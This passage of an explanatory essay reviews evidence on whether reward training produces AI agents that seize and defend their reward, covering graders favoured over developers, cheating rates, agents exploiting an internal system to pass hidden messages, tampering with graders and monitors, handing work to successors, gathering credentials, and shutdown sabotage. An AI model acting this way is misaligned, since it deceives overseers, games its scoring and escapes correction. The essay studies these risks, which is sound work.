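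An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows how much that reasoning can matter. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

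| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions came from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even against its developers' wishes. In separate tests of coding style, the models also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers as training went on. When two other authorities conflicted, the models' behaviour changed relatively little over training. So training had made them more responsive to the grader in particular, not just easier to influence with documents.

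But the late version still completed the task when it broke its promise, so in this test it didn't choose reward over the task in Turner's sense. One of the paper's selected examples comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that the grader would reward an even one and gave that instead.

Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. A model that values approval for its own sake would have a reason to guard its reward channel forever. If approval is only a means, the model would no longer value the channel once graders couldn't affect its actual goal, and it might then fight people over that goal instead.

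Turner has said what published result would prove his prediction wrong. A model trained by standard methods, with no instruction to maximize reward, would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Hacker-Opus is a strong candidate because it tried to take over its grader and was willing to edit its reward function. Whether it counts depends on how reliably it prefers reward to the task, and a critic could object that training on 80 environments chosen for their flaws isn't standard. Even if it counts, it would show only that training can produce a reward optimizer, not that it usually does.

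### Are newer models less likely to cheat?

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Of three studies that compared models, two generally found more cheating among the more capable ones, though in each, one company's models were an exception, and the third found less. If cheating did increase steadily with ability, very advanced models would probably all cheat. Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80 percent of its attempts at a task. The rate was the same when the prompt said "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

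The latest models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

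A lower rate means less harm per task, but companies are giving models more tasks. A model that cheats at a tenth of its predecessor's rate will cheat as many times if people use it for ten times as many tasks.

It is also unclear what has changed inside the models. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing what it wants. They found that some models recognized a test of reward-seeking and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test held out of training, which is some evidence of a deeper change. For the argument about humanity, it matters whether the models have stopped wanting high scores or have only learned when cheating won't be rewarded.

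### When people step in

Most of the evidence concerns the argument's first step, in which an AI seizes control of its reward. It supports the claim that reward training can lead a model to tamper with the process that scores it, at least when cheating earns reward during training. But it counts against the stronger claim that such training inevitably produces an agent that wants reward forever. There is little evidence about what a model does when people try to take the reward back, which the argument's later steps depend on.

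The most relevant case happened inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Rogero reports that models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. According to Rogero, agents often escalate when developers close off one way to cheat.

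An agent that can get around repairs to its reward channel may have less reason to fight the people who make them. The model of restoration risk assumed that an agent could never seize its reward a second time. If an agent with γ = 0.999 and h = 0.001 instead gets nothing for ten steps after each restoration and then regains the channel, its position is worth about 990 rather than 500. It would then need a 99 percent chance of winning, rather than 50 percent, to justify an attack.

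Researchers have tested resistance to shutdown more directly. *SurvAIval* (2026) divides self-preservation by AI agents into four forms: open argument, delay, covert behaviour such as misreporting results, and direct intervention such as cancelling a shutdown. It cites earlier experiments in which agents copied themselves or sabotaged a shutdown script. These results show that trained models sometimes resist correction, but they give no evidence that models do so to protect a reward they have seized. An agent may sabotage a shutdown just to finish its task, and Hacker-Opus, the model that most clearly sought a high score, showed no sign of self-preservation.

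Both Hacker-Opus and the agents in the Hugging Face incident interfered with systems that monitored them. They did this for a score, but such interference makes it harder for people to correct a model, so it is the closest these cases come to the third link, resistance.

A limit to one episode also offers less protection as companies give models longer tasks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for somebody to notice a problem and step in.

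Groups of agents can weaken this protection further. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that set up the message board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its work to a successor with more. The group's cheating projects outlasted many of the agents that worked on them. Even if each agent cared only about its own run, a project could continue after people stopped any one of them.

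The handover is also weak evidence for the fourth link, resource acquisition. Agents in several of these incidents collected computing power, credentials or access to other systems to help them with a test. But they were still trying to earn a score, and there is no sign that any of them gathered resources to protect a reward it had already secured. The fifth link, victory, is untested because none of these agents had to keep control of a reward channel against people determined to take it back.

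Cohen expected a capable agent to do nothing recognizable as tampering until it could prevent people from shutting it down. These models tampered long before they could do that, and developers caught many of them. This doesn't refute Cohen, who was describing far more advanced agents, but it is a reason not to assume that the first reward-seekers will wait that long and give no warning.
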